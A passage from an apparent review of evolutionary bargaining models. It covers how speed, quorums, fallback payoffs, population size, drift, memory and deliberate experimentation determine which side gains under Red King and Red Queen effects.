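Each entry is a tipping point, where L equals H times the chance that the High demand succeeds. With demands of 4 and 6, adding a second partner shifts the advantage to the fast side if High needs only one partner to demand Low. With demands of 3 and 7, adding a second partner shifts the advantage to the slow side if High needs both partners to demand Low.

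*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), a review of the field, attributes the reversal of the Red King effect to the nonlinear dynamics that extra players introduce. The payoffs are nonlinear in both two-partner columns, but the tipping point moves in opposite directions, depending on whether extra partners make a demand more or less likely to succeed.

In this division, a quorum leaves both conventions intact, because the accommodating side gets L whatever happens. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, accommodators who miss the quorum lose c/M. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) sets out the general condition for games of this type. A player gains by contributing only when exactly M − 1 others contribute, because the contribution is wasted if it doesn't complete the quorum and unnecessary if the others have already met it.

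Gokhale and Traulsen examined groups of three in which population 1 needs one accommodator (M₁ = 1) and population 2 needs one, two or three (M₂). When M₂ = 1, the game is symmetric and has the two usual conventions. When M₂ is higher, a pattern can last only if no member of either population would gain by switching alone. With b = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs before and after a switch are as follows.

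| Pattern | Population 1 | Population 2 if M₂ = 2 | Population 2 if M₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demands, 2 accommodates | stays (2, against 1.67) | switches (−0.5 to 0) | switches (−0.33 to 0) |
| 1 accommodates, 2 demands | stays (1, against 0) | stays (2, against 1.67) | switches (0 to 1.67) |
| Both accommodate | switches (1.67 to 2) | switches (1.67 to 2) | stays (1.67, against 0) |
| Both demand | switches (0 to 1) | stays (0, against −0.5) | stays (0, against −0.33) |

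At M₂ = 2, only the convention that favours population 2 survives. If population 1 demands, an accommodator in population 2 is the only one in its group, so it lowers its own payoff without producing the benefit and does better to stop. Population 1 cannot hold out for the larger share because population 2 has nothing to gain by giving in, so population 2 benefits from being unable to yield.

From some starting mixes, the two populations still never reach that convention and instead circle indefinitely. This happens because population 2 does better by accommodating when between about 15% and 90% of population 1 accommodates, and by demanding outside that range. Gokhale and Traulsen found that almost all the other starting mixes lead to the convention favouring population 2.

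At M₂ = 3, no pattern in the table lasts. Population 2 now does better by accommodating only when more than about 41% of population 1 accommodates, while population 1 does better by demanding when more than 44% of population 2 accommodates. If both populations start out mostly accommodating, population 1 shifts towards demanding, and population 2 follows once its quorum becomes too unlikely. With few accommodators left in population 2, population 1 goes back to accommodating, which makes accommodating worthwhile for population 2 again. This cycle resembles an arms race and covers almost the whole square.

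Population 2 got the larger share when the quorum was two accommodators, but it averages zero when the quorum is three. Its demanders never get anything, because a group of three that includes a demander cannot have three accommodators. The gains and losses of its accommodators cancel exactly over a full cycle of the replicator equations.

Gokhale and Traulsen's calculations for these thresholds use equal adaptation rates, so they do not show a change of speed reversing the outcome. They show that a quorum can outweigh the effect of speed by removing the convention one side wants. If the quorum removes both conventions, the question of which side speed favors no longer arises. A different speed could not restore a missing convention, because whether anyone gains by switching depends only on the payoffs.

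The cycles are more sensitive to the choice of equations. Another version of the replicator dynamics, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, divides each population's rate of change by its average payoff. Gokhale and Traulsen found that under this version the endless cycles become spirals towards a steady mix of accommodators and demanders. At M₂ = 2, far fewer starting points lead to the surviving convention. The same conventions are stable in both versions, so the findings about stability are safer to rely on.

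If both populations need two accommodators in a group of three, neither convention is stable. Whichever population accommodated would meet only demanders and always be one accommodator short. The only stable uniform pattern is for everyone to demand and get nothing.

If every member of the group must accommodate, on both sides, there is no larger share to win. Gao and colleagues found that universal accommodation is then stable, because a single demander destroys the benefit for everyone, including itself. They also classify universal demanding as unstable, but if a lone accommodator loses c/M, as in the payoffs above, both patterns are stable and the populations must coordinate to reach the better one.

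All of these quorum results assume that a player's partners come only from the other population, which fits the examples poorly. Gokhale and Traulsen motivate quorums by observing that saving a caterpillar from a predator takes a certain number of ants, and that client fish prefer cleaning stations with two cleaner fish to stations with one. In both cases, members of the same species make up the quorum together. If ants could count on other ants, an accommodating population could meet a quorum of two or three on its own, and the conventions that disappear in the model might survive. Analyzing a real case therefore requires asking who can help fill the quorum as well as how many it takes.

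### Three or more populations

Shibasaki (2019), in *The evolutionary game of interspecific mutualism in the multi-species model*, added more species rather than more players from the same two populations. All the species in the model interact with one another, as when several unpalatable species share the same warning colours. Shibasaki derived conditions for stable outcomes with any number of species and found no simple relationship between how fast a species evolves and how it fares. The model can predict whether faster evolution is an advantage for the relatively fast species, but this is difficult for the slow ones because their fate depends on what happens to the fast ones.

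A three-population snowdrift game, simpler than Shibasaki's model, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each group has one member from each population, one accommodator is enough, and b = 2 and c = 1. In every stable convention, one population accommodates and the other two demand. Suppose also that the first population adapts far faster than the second, and the second far faster than the third.

The fastest population responds to the starting mixes of the other two. If they contain too few accommodators, it accommodates, and the others can both demand. Otherwise it demands, which leaves the other two in a two-player game. The middle population then accommodates if less than two thirds of the slowest population does. If the middle population demands as well, the slowest has to accommodate.

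With evenly spread starting mixes, the fastest population ends up accommodating 32% of the time, the middle one 35% and the slowest 33%. The middle population does worst, so success does not follow the order of speed. Predicting the outcome for the fastest requires knowing only how the others start. Predicting it for the slowest also requires working out what each faster population will do first.

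## Comparing the two sides' payoffs and costs of disagreement

In the 10-unit division, both sides have so far received nothing when their demands clashed. But a side may have something to fall back on, like a seller with a second buyer waiting, who loses little when the first one walks away. Such a side can risk demanding High more often, which lowers its tipping point. The tipping point is higher for a side that a failed deal would hurt.

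### How a fallback moves the tipping point

Let z be a population's no-deal payoff, and suppose a share p of the other population demands Low. Demanding Low still pays L with any partner. Demanding High pays H with probability p and z otherwise, so the two are equal when

L = pH + (1 − p)z, which gives p* = (L − z)/(H − z)

This formula and the results below for unequal fallbacks are derived here, not taken from published work. A negative z means a failed deal leaves a party worse off than not bargaining at all.

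| No-deal payoff z | p* with demands of 4 and 6 | p* with demands of 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 |

The tipping point passes one half at z = 2L − H. With demands of 4 and 6, speed becomes an advantage only when each side's fallback payoff is above 2. With demands of 3 and 7, speed is already an advantage at z = 0 and becomes a disadvantage only when each side's fallback payoff is below −1.

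The formula holds only while z is below L. A population whose fallback is better than the Low share never gains by accommodating, so the convention in which it accommodates disappears. It then gets the larger share however fast or slowly it adapts, provided the other side still prefers Low to no deal.

### Whose fallback counts

Each population's tipping point depends only on its own no-deal payoff. Let population 1 be the slow one, with no-deal payoff z₁ and tipping point p₁, and let population 2 be the fast one, with no-deal payoff z₂ and tipping point p₂.

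As with unequal group sizes, only p₂ matters when the speed gap is very large. Suppose 45% of the slow population demands 4 and the rest demand 6. With no fallback, a member of the fast population earns 2.7 on average by demanding 6 and 4 by demanding 4, so the fast population accommodates and the slow one learns to demand. With a fallback of 3, demanding 6 earns 4.35, so the fast population demands and the slow one has to give way. From evenly spread starting mixes, an extremely fast population wins with probability

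1 − p₂ = (H − L)/(H − z₂)

With demands of 4 and 6, side 2 does better by demanding 6 as long as the share of side 1 that also demands 6 is below a threshold. That threshold is 33% when side 2's fallback payoff, z₂, is 0, 50% when it is 2 and 67% when it is 3. A good enough fallback therefore turns a Red King effect into a Red Queen effect.

At moderate speed gaps, the slow side's payoffs matter too. The earlier formula for the boundary between the basins becomes

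D₁(f) = r · [(H − z₂)/(H − z₁)] · D₂(s)

Here s and f are the starting shares of accommodators in the slow and fast populations, r is the speed ratio, and D₁ and D₂ measure distance from p₁ and p₂. The general method of describing basin boundaries through a conserved quantity is established, and *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) credits it to Zhang and Hofbauer. The paper also proves that its own construction gives the exact basins when each side has two strategies. With three or more strategies, the construction generally captures only part of a basin, so the formula does not carry over to a division that also allows a demand of 5.

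The slow side's fallback enters this formula twice. It sets p₁, the share of accommodators the slow side needs to meet before demanding High is its better choice. It also affects the fraction in square brackets, which adjusts the speed ratio for how much each side can gain or lose. A population with a good fallback has less to gain or lose from demanding High, so it responds more slowly. If the fast side has a fallback of 3 and the slow side has none, an eightfold speed gap has the effect of a fourfold one.

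Integrating the area on each side of the boundary gives the share of evenly spread starting points from which the fast side wins, with demands of 4 and 6:

| Fast side's fallback | Slow side's fallback | Equal speeds | Eightfold gap | Extremely large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 73% | 72% | 67% |
| 0 | 3 | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 67% |

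When the fast side adapts eight times as fast as the slow side, giving the slow side a fallback of 3 lowers the fast side's chances from 40% to 30% if the fast side has no fallback, and from 72% to 60% if it also has a fallback of 3. These differences vanish as the gap in speed widens.

When the fast side has a fallback of 3 and the slow side has none, the fast side wins from most starting points, which counts as a Red Queen effect. But it would win from slightly more starting points if both sides adapted at the same speed, so its advantage comes from the fallback. Speed itself helps when both sides have a fallback of 3.

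### Simulations with unequal fallbacks

Philosophers who study inequality have simulated the same situation as a difference in power. In *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, Bruner and O'Connor (2016) modelled academics of different rank who have to divide the work and credit for a joint project. A failed collaboration may end a graduate student's career but do very little harm to an established professor's. They found that the less powerful partner can end up disadvantaged.

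In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor describes tests of three kinds of advantage: a higher payoff when there is no deal, a higher background income regardless of how the bargain goes, and a better option outside bargaining. Each made a group more likely to reach the convention it preferred.

Background income cannot change the tipping point, because adding the same amount to L, H and z leaves (L − z)/(H − z) unchanged. But it can change how fast a group adapts. Some versions of the replicator dynamics divide by a population's average payoff. In these, a large background income makes the payoff differences between strategies small relative to the average, so the richer group adapts more slowly. Slower adaptation is an advantage in games with a tipping point above one half, so an apparent effect of wealth in those games may be a Red King effect.

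*Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2022) shows how a fallback can change the outcome when agents respond to what they remember. Two players can demand 4, 5 or 6. The first remembers the second demanding 5 once and 6 three times, and the second remembers the first demanding 4 four times. If neither has a fallback, the first does best by demanding 4 and the second by demanding 6, and they keep making those demands. If the first player gets 4 when a deal fails, demanding 5 would have earned 17 against the remembered demands, while 4 or 6 would have earned 16, so the first player demands 5. In the next two rounds, all three demands look equally good to this player, who may happen to pick 6 both times. The second player then learns to demand 4, which reverses the convention.

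Their main simulations used two groups of equal size with the same learning rule, so a difference in learning speed cannot explain the effect they found. In a population of ten, giving one person a fallback made that person's whole group more likely to end up demanding High. Members of the other group who met this person learned to expect tougher bargaining, and they acted on that expectation with everyone in the person's group. Anyone applying the check therefore needs to know about a group's best-placed members as well as its typical member. The advantage did not spread when each person bargained with a single fixed partner from the start, because nobody could apply what they learned from one partner to another.

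LaCroix and O'Connor also cite a 1993 proof by Young that a similar model settles in the long run on the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal payoffs. If those payoffs are 3 and 0, the product is 12 when the side with the higher no-deal payoff gets 6, 10 when they split evenly and 6 when that side gets 4.

### When a clash costs both sides more

The tipping point also moves when disagreement becomes worse for everyone. In the Hawk-Dove game that Amadae and Watts simulated, players compete over a prize V by either demanding (Hawk) or accommodating (Dove), and a fight costs C.

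| | Partner plays Dove | Partner plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove's payoff | V/2 | 0 |
| Hawk's payoff | V | (V − C)/2 |

Against a Hawk, Dove is better by (C − V)/2. Against a Dove, Hawk is better by V/2. Dividing the first advantage by the sum of the two gives

p* = 1 − V/C

The no-deal formula does not apply directly here, because two Doves split the whole prize, whereas two people who demand Low leave part of it unclaimed. But by the same logic, a worse clash raises the tipping point.

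Amadae and Watts held V at 10 and varied C from 11.11 to 100. The smaller, faster-learning group ranged from 10% to 50% of the 200 agents. In the baseline experiment, each agent first played Hawk with probability V/C, then chose the best reply to everything it remembered. Each combination of C and group size had 2,000 runs.

| Cost of a fight, C | Each side's payoff from a fight | p* | Group with the advantage |
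|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −45 | 0.9 | larger, slower-learning |
| 25 | −7.5 | 0.6 | larger, slower-learning, but less reliably |
| 20 | −5 | 0.5 | neither |
| 11.11 | −0.56 | 0.1 | smaller, faster-learning |

The advantage switched from one group to the other at a cost of C = 20, exactly the value given by the formula, even when one group was nine times the size of the other. When the groups were equal in size, neither had an advantage at any value of C. The effects were decisive only when the group sizes were very unequal and C was far from 20.

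The baseline opening rule puts both groups right at the tipping point on average, so it gives neither an obvious advantage. One group likely does better because agents overreact to their first few encounters. When C = 100, nine out of ten opening moves are Dove. Most agents therefore remember only a Dove after their first match, and their best reply is Hawk. Most agents in both groups then play Hawk, and the faster learners are the first to switch to Dove. When C = 11.11, nine out of ten opening moves are Hawk, so most agents switch to Dove, and the faster learners are the first to notice that they can demand more.

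These results support the tipping-point test in a model with individual agents, limited experience and chance, none of which the replicator equations include. They do not test the case where the two groups have different payoffs, since a fight was equally harmful to both groups. Each convention also divided the payoffs as unequally as possible, giving everything to one side.

### Rewards for accommodating together

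Gao and colleagues changed a different payoff, the one that players get when several of them accommodate. The collective reward they added to the group snowdrift game represents either outside resources or the extra value of joint effort. If k members of a group accommodate (here k is a number of players, not the payoff in the two-strategy table) and the quorum is met, the reward is

w(1 − 1/k)

The parameter w sets the size of this additional payoff. Gao and colleagues give it to every member of the group, including the demanders, because they assume nobody can tell who accommodated. An accommodator gets b − c/k + w(1 − 1/k), and a demander gets b + w(1 − 1/k).

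A lone accommodator produces no reward, since 1 − 1/1 is zero. A second accommodator raises the reward to w/2 for everyone. This makes demanding less tempting when others accommodate, so the tipping point rises. In pairs with b = 2 and c = 1, the payoff from mutual accommodation rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + w/2, and the tipping point becomes 2/(3 − w).

In the main example, a growing reward shifted the advantage from the faster species to the slower one. The groups had 20 members, with b = 2, c = 1, a quorum of one and an eightfold difference in speed. The shift went one way because a shared reward can only raise the tipping point. In pairs, where the tipping point is already above one half, the reward simply strengthened the Red King effect.

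The reward has to be large to have this effect in a big group. Setting p = 1/2 in their payoffs shows where the advantage changes sides:

| Group size | Reward w at which p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.3 |

In a group of 20, w must be more than four times the basic benefit of 2. One more accommodator hardly changes the reward when many others already accommodate. Going from 18 to 19 raises it only from 94.4% to 94.7% of w. Gao and colleagues found that the two conventions are stable only while w is less than c times the number of partners (19 here). Above that limit, universal accommodation is stable instead.

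They then gave the two species different rewards for joint accommodation (w), again in groups of five with an eightfold gap in speed. With the slow species' w fixed at 1, varying the fast species' w could shift the advantage in either direction. By the argument about extreme speed, a very fast species usually wins if its own w is below 1.24 and usually loses if it is above. A larger reward for joint accommodation therefore makes a species more likely to accommodate.

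The same happened when both species adapted at the same rate. The basins were equal when the rewards were equal, but unequal rewards favoured the species with the smaller reward. Gao and colleagues attribute this to that species' stronger tendency to freeload.

### Why a larger basin can come with a smaller payoff

Judging the winner by basin size works when both sides have the same payoffs, but Gao and colleagues needed a measure that also covers unequal ones. They weight each convention's payoff by the size of its basin. Let S₁ be the share of starting points that lead to the convention in which species 1 accommodates, and S₂ the share that lead to the other. The expected benefits are

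B₁ = S₁(b₁ − c₁) + S₂b₁

B₂ = S₁b₂ + S₂(b₂ − c₂)

Since S₁ and S₂ add up to 1, these simplify to B₁ = b₁ − S₁c₁ and B₂ = b₂ − S₂c₂. Each species gets its full benefit minus the product of its cost of accommodating and how often it has to accommodate.

Suppose two species interact in pairs, both have a cost of 1, and the benefit is 5 for species 1 and 2 for species 2. Species 1 has so much to lose from a failed interaction that its tipping point is 0.89. If it also adapts extremely fast, it gets its preferred convention from only 11% of starting points. Species 2 gets its preferred convention from the other 89%, but its expected benefit is 1.89, compared with 4.11 for species 1, so ranking the species by basin size gives the opposite order from ranking them by payoff.

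The formula leaves out any collective reward. In a group of five, a demander at its preferred convention meets four accommodators and gets b + 3w/4, but the formula includes only b. The omission doesn't change which species comes out ahead if the two have identical payoffs. If their rewards are unequal, the formula understates what the better-rewarded species gets when it wins.

Comparing B₁ with B₂ also assumes that both species' payoffs are on a common scale, which is hard to justify when one is counted in ant offspring and the other in caterpillar offspring. Comparing one side's expected payoff at two speeds avoids this problem. In the example, species 1 would win from 67% of starting points if it were extremely slow, which would raise its expected payoff from 4.11 to 4.67. Species 1 therefore does worse by adapting faster, even though its expected payoff is higher than species 2's at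 either speed.

The 10-unit division is simpler, because the units are the same for both sides and every convention gives one side H and the other L. The side whose preferred convention has the larger basin therefore also gets the larger average share. A fallback affects which convention the populations reach, but neither side receives it once they have settled. A side with a fallback of 3 that still ends up accommodating gets 4, the same as it would with no fallback.

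## Checking population size, random drift and the time horizon

The basin calculations so far treat each population as infinitely large. The strategy with the higher payoff then always spreads, so two populations that have reached a convention never leave it. In a finite population, a strategy with a lower payoff sometimes spreads by chance. This drift can eventually move the populations from one convention to the other. Veller and colleagues added drift to the two-strategy game and found that the side with the advantage when the populations first settle on a convention often has the disadvantage over longer periods.

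### Four ways to be fast

Their model takes two populations, of sizes N₁ and N₂, through many small steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Every individual gets its average payoff against the other population.
2. A payoff π becomes a fitness of 1 + wπ, where w is the selection strength. At w = 0.05, a payoff of 2 gives a fitness of 1.1 and a payoff of 1 gives 1.05.
3. In one of the populations, one individual reproduces and one dies. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, but death is random.
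4. The offspring takes the dead individual's place. It has its parent's strategy, except that a rare mutation may switch it to the other one.

Biologists call this a Moran process. It can also describe imitation, where a person drops one strategy and copies somebody else's. A generation is N₁ + N₂ steps, so each individual has one turn on average.

The replicator equations have a single multiplier for each population's speed. In this model, speed has four sources:

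- A shorter generation time gives a population more turns.
- A higher mutation rate supplies new strategies more often.
- Stronger selection makes payoff differences matter more.
- A larger population has less drift, so selection works more reliably.

Among people who imitate one another, the first source corresponds to how often they reconsider, the second to how often they try something different, and the third to how strongly success affects whom they copy.

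Veller and colleagues varied one source at a time. They measured short-run results after 50 generations, from every possible starting mix, and long-run results after 50,000 generations, when the starting mix no longer mattered. Their summary also covers the arms race between hosts and parasites, and is restated here in terms of which side gains.

| Source of speed | Arms race: short run | Arms race: long run | Small k: short run | Small k: long run | Large k: short run | Large k: long run |
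|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | fast | fast | fast | neither | slow | neither |
| More mutation | neither | fast | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Stronger selection | fast | fast | fast | slow | slow | fast |
| Larger population | fast | fast | fast | slow | slow | fast |

The short-run entries come from calculations with particular settings, and the long-run entries are exact when mutation is extremely rare. The exact results for selection strength and population size cover small differences between fairly large populations, though numerical checks suggest they also hold for larger differences.

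The short-run columns agree with the replicator equations. In the long run, the dividing line is k = 1/(1 + w). At w = 0.05 this is 0.95, which is close to k = 1, where the tipping point is one half. Stronger selection lowers the line, to about 0.87 at w = 0.15, so a game with k = 0.9 already counts as large there.

### The arms race, where speed keeps paying

In the arms-race game, each population has two strategies. Population 1 gets a payoff of 1 if the strategies match and 0 if they don't, and population 2 gets the reverse.

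With 50 individuals on each side, w = 0.05 and very rare mutation, two populations that evolve at the same speed are each ahead half the time. If one has a generation time ten times longer, it is ahead only 16% of the time, according to the formula in Veller and colleagues. A mutation rate ten times lower has the same effect, because only the ratio of mutation rate to generation time matters. A slow-breeding host could therefore keep up with a fast-breeding parasite by mutating more. Veller and colleagues point to a similar pattern in bacteria, which often evolve much higher mutation rates when viruses attack them.

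Mutation rate makes no difference in the first 50 generations because few mutants appear in that time. At the rate used, a population of 50 produces only two or three.

### Why the advantage reverses in bargaining

When the two populations have the same size N and selection strength w, and mutation is very rare, nearly all the time goes to four uniform patterns. Relative to 1 for each convention, the time spent in the other two is:

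both demand: [1/(1 + w)]^(N − 1)

both accommodate: [(1 + kw)/(1 + 2w)]^(N − 1)

With N = 50 and w = 0.05, the shares of time are:

| Pattern | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 demands, population 2 accommodates | 47.1% | 41.4% |
| Population 1 accommodates, population 2 demands | 47.1% | 41.4% |
| Both demand | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Both accommodate | 1.5% | 13.4% |

These formulas include neither generation time nor mutation rate, so the populations spend equal time in the two conventions however much they differ in either. The population with more mutants is usually the one that moves into a convention and the one that drifts back out, and the two effects cancel exactly.

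Selection strength and population size don't cancel. To see why, suppose population 1 demands and population 2 accommodates. Moving to the other convention takes two changes. First, one population has to drift into a strategy that pays it less. Then selection carries one of the populations into the new convention. The first change is the rare one, and it can happen in two ways:

- Population 1 drifts into accommodating, which lowers its payoff from 2 to k.
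- Population 2 drifts into demanding, which lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.

A mutant with no effect on fitness has a 2% chance of taking over a population of 50. At k = 1.5, a single accommodator in population 1 has a 1.1% chance, and a single demander in population 2 has a 0.5% chance. A convention therefore usually ends when the side that prefers it drifts into accommodating. A population drifts more easily when selection is weak or the population is small, so the slow side loses its preferred convention more often than the fast side does.

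At k = 0.5, accommodating lowers population 1's payoff much more, and the accommodator's chance falls to 0.2%. A convention now usually ends when the accommodating side drifts into demanding. Drifting easily is an advantage here because it gets a population out of the convention it does worse in.

The paper's supporting material shows how large the effects can be. The next table gives the share of time the populations spend near each side's preferred convention when one population is ten times as fast in a single respect and mutation is rare but not vanishingly rare.

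| Tenfold difference in | k = 0.5: slow side's convention | k = 0.5: fast side's convention | k = 1.5: slow side's convention | k = 1.5: fast side's convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | 44% | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Mutation rate | 50% | 49.9% | 49% | 49% |
| Selection strength | 68% | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Population size | 76% | 24% | 13% | 86% |

The smaller population in the last row has 25 members and the larger has 250. At k = 1.5, small size gives a population an advantage in the short run, but in the long run that population spends only about an eighth of the time near the convention it prefers.

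Much smaller differences also matter. With 100 individuals on each side and w = 0.15 for both, Veller and colleagues raised one population's selection strength to 0.16. This raised the ratio of time in that population's preferred convention to time in the other by 35% at k = 1.5 and lowered it by 30% at k = 0.8. Increasing the population from 100 to 105 had effects of similar size.

A rough calculation shows where the 35% comes from. At k = 1.5, a demander facing accommodators is 6.12% fitter than an accommodator when w = 0.15, and 6.45% fitter when w = 0.16. The formula for the time shares raises these fitness ratios to the 99th power, so the tiny difference between them becomes a factor of about 1.36. Selection strength in a real population is hard to estimate to within a few per cent, so the model is better at predicting which side gains than how much it gains.

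### When mutation is common

The finding that generation time and mutation rate have no long-run effect depends on rare mutation. Even in the table above, shorter generations give the fast side 56% against 44% at k = 0.5. For very weak selection, Veller and colleagues derived a formula that also allows frequent mutation. The share of encounters that follow population 1's preferred convention, minus the share that follow population 2's, is

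A(1 − k)ε(μ₂ − μ₁)

Here εμ₁ and εμ₂ are the two mutation rates, and A is a positive number that depends on population size, selection strength and mutation. The population that mutates less does better when k is below 1 and worse when k is above 1. The effect is usually small. With 50 individuals on each side, w = 0.005, k = 0.5 and mutation rates of 0.1% and 1%, the advantage is less than half a percentage point.

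Very frequent mutation can also overturn the result for selection strength. At k = 1.5, with mutation a hundred times more common than in the table, the populations spent 46% of the time at the convention the weakly selected population prefers and 35% at the other. The rare-mutation results alone are therefore not enough when the check is applied to people who experiment constantly.

### How long the long run takes

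The long run begins once the populations have moved between conventions often enough that the starting mix no longer matters. The time this takes is called the mixing time. Veller and colleagues found that, in populations of about 50, the mixing time was roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations for the bargaining game and 100 to 1,000 for the arms race.

In bargaining, the wait increases very quickly with population size, because a whole population has to change against its own interest. When selection is strong in at least one population, they estimate that the mixing time is proportional to

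e^(Nw)/(Nwεμ)

At k = 1.5 and w = 0.05, the easier way out of a convention requires a single mutant accommodator to take over a population of demanders. About one such mutant in 93 succeeds in a population of 50, compared with about one in 4,200 in a population of 200 and fewer than one in 400 billion in a population of 1,000. Large populations under strong selection will therefore stay, for any period that matters, at the first convention they reach, so the short-run results apply to them.

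Arms races don't have this problem. Each change benefits the population that makes it, and large populations produce favourable mutants more often. A larger population therefore reaches the long run sooner when selection is strong.

The long-run results for bargaining apply best to small populations, or to large ones divided into small groups with little contact between them. Veller and colleagues note that many species in mutualisms live this way. The long-run shares can also be read as a snapshot of many separate pairs of populations that have all been interacting for a long time. If k = 1.5 and the two sides differ only in selection strength, most of those pairs should be at the convention that favours the more strongly selected side.

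### When any division is possible

The reversal over time comes from a game with two strategies. Veller and colleagues also simulated a version in which each side can demand any share of a resource. If the demands are compatible, each side gets a weighted average of the two demands, with weight α on its own. At α = 1, each side gets what it demanded, as in the ordinary division.

Both populations started at a demand of zero and could change only by small mutations. At α = 0.75, where a side's own demand matters most, a population that was twice as fast in any of the four respects typically had the larger demand by the time the two demands added up to the whole resource. This fits the earlier finding that speed helps when both sides start out accommodating.

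The faster side also did better in the long run if its speed came from stronger selection or larger size. Once the resource is fully divided, anyone who demands more gets nothing, so higher demands rarely spread. A slightly lower demand reduces the payoff only a little and can spread by drift, most easily in the weakly selected population. The other population then does better by claiming what is left over. Over many repetitions, this gives the strongly selected side a larger share.

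So there was no reversal at α = 0.75. But the short-run advantage came from starting at zero, and none of the simulations started with excessive demands. At α = 0.25, where each side benefits mainly from the other's activity, the slower side had the advantage in both periods.

### Memory and mistakes

Economists reached a different long-run result by modelling people who learn from past deals. In Peyton Young's *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), a convention can end because people make mistakes and others remember them. Agastya (1994) sets out the model in full in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*. In each period, one member of each population bargains, usually choosing the best response to a random sample of recent deals but occasionally making a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the populations spend nearly all their time at the convention that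 takes the most mistakes to dislodge.

In the 10-unit division, suppose people can demand any multiple of 0.1. Side 1 gets x, side 2 gets 10 − x, and a few members of side 2 mistakenly ask for 0.1 more. If these demands make up a fraction q of a side 1 member's sample, still demanding x yields x(1 − q) on average, while asking for 0.1 less yields x − 0.1 for certain. Side 1 gives way once q exceeds 0.1/x, which takes about 0.1s₁/x mistakes in a sample of s₁ deals. Similarly, side 2 gives way after about 0.1s₂/(10 − x) mistakes by side 1 in a sample of s₂ deals.

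If side 1 samples 200 deals and side 2 samples 100, an even split is easier to shift in side 1's favour, because it takes about four mistakes to make side 1 concede but only about two to make side 2 concede. Each side concedes after three mistakes when side 1 gets 6⅔ and side 2 gets 3⅓. Shares are therefore proportional to sample sizes, at least when people value each unit equally.

The side with the shorter memory needs to see fewer unusual demands before it reacts, so it adapts faster and gets less. O'Connor treats both this result and Gallo's work on networks as cases of the Red King effect. The memory result also fits the tipping-point test, because the choice is between neighbouring demands such as 4.9 and 5. The tipping point for those is 4.9/5, or 0.98, far above one half.

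Agastya added a rule that if the two demands leave part of the surplus unclaimed, each side also gets a fixed fraction of the remainder. Suppose both sides sample the same number of deals, and side 1 gets half of any remainder while side 2 gets none. Side 1 seems better placed in any single deal, but in the long run it gets only 3⅓ of the 10 units. It loses little by asking for less, since it recovers part of the difference whenever the other side hasn't raised its demand, so it concedes after fewer mistakes.

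### Deliberate high demands

People often break with a convention on purpose, as when a tenant refuses the customary crop share to hold out for a better one. In *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) assume that people depart from the best reply only to try for an outcome they would prefer. They conclude that the side that experiments more often and has fewer members has the advantage.

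An example with demands of 3 and 7 shows why. The accommodating side can overturn the convention if more than 57% of its members demand 7 at the same time, because the other side then does better by demanding 3. Suppose each member independently demands 7 with a probability of 10% in each period. A group of 10 needs at least six members to demand 7, which has a chance of about 1 in 6,800. A group of 20 needs at least 12, which has a chance of about 1 in 17 million. If the probability for each member of the group of 10 doubles to 20%, the group's chance rises to about 1 in 157.

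More experimentation therefore helps a side if it consists of deliberate high demands, but can hurt if it consists of random errors. With the same demands of 3 and 7, the convention also breaks down if more than 43% of the demanding side ask for 3 by mistake, because the accommodating side then does better by asking for 7. This takes fewer errors than breaking the convention through high demands, so the side that makes more errors loses its preferred convention more often. With demands of 4 and 6, the thresholds are 33% for high demands and 67% for low ones, so random errors usually help the side that makes them.

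The main formal result in Naidu and colleagues concerns group size. In a finely graded division with equally valued units, each group's share is proportional to the size of the other group, so a group of 10 gets 6⅔ units against a group of 20. (Part of their proposition has the direction the wrong way round, but the text and the proof both favour the smaller group.)

Deliberate experimentation makes the most difference in what economists call a contract game, where a deal fails unless both sides name the same terms. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three possible contracts, which pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. When both sides start at the last contract, side 2 does better by switching to the middle one if just one in 21 members of side 1 names it by accident. If only deliberate attempts are possible, side 2 has to start the change, and three quarters of its members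 must name the middle contract before side 1 gives up its 36. In the long run, random errors lead to the contract that pays 12 and 20, while deliberate experimentation leads to the one that pays 5 and 60.

These long-run outcomes can also take an extremely long time to arrive. An event with a 1 in 17 million chance per period may never happen in a real society, and larger groups or longer memories make it even rarer.

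### Why the long-run results disagree

These models differ in what it takes to break a convention. Hwang and Newton (2014), in *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*, distinguish how easily people make an error from how easily the other side responds to it. They illustrate this with a contract game between sides α and β. The conventions give α and β payoffs of (7, 5), (6, 6) or (5, 7), and a fourth possible contract gives them (0, 10).

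| Who plays and how they err | Long-run payoffs (α, β) |
|---|---|
| One player on each side; costly errors are rarer | 6, 6 |
| Ten players on each side; all errors are equally likely | 5, 7 |
| Ten players on each side; costly errors are rarer | 7, 5 |

With one player on each side, a single error is enough to change the other's best reply, so only how much the player loses by making it matters. The even split lasts longest because the worse-off side loses more by departing from it than from any other split. With ten players on each side and equally likely errors, the number of errors needed to provoke a response matters instead. β responds quickly to some of α's errors because it could get 10, and this helps β. When both the loss and the number of errors matter, α does better than when only one of them does.

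The outcome changes again when the only errors are deliberate high demands. Hwang and Newton found that the two sides then receive equal payoffs in large populations of equal size where errors that lose more payoff are rarer. A later version, *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, stresses that this happens even when the two sides have unequal opportunities.

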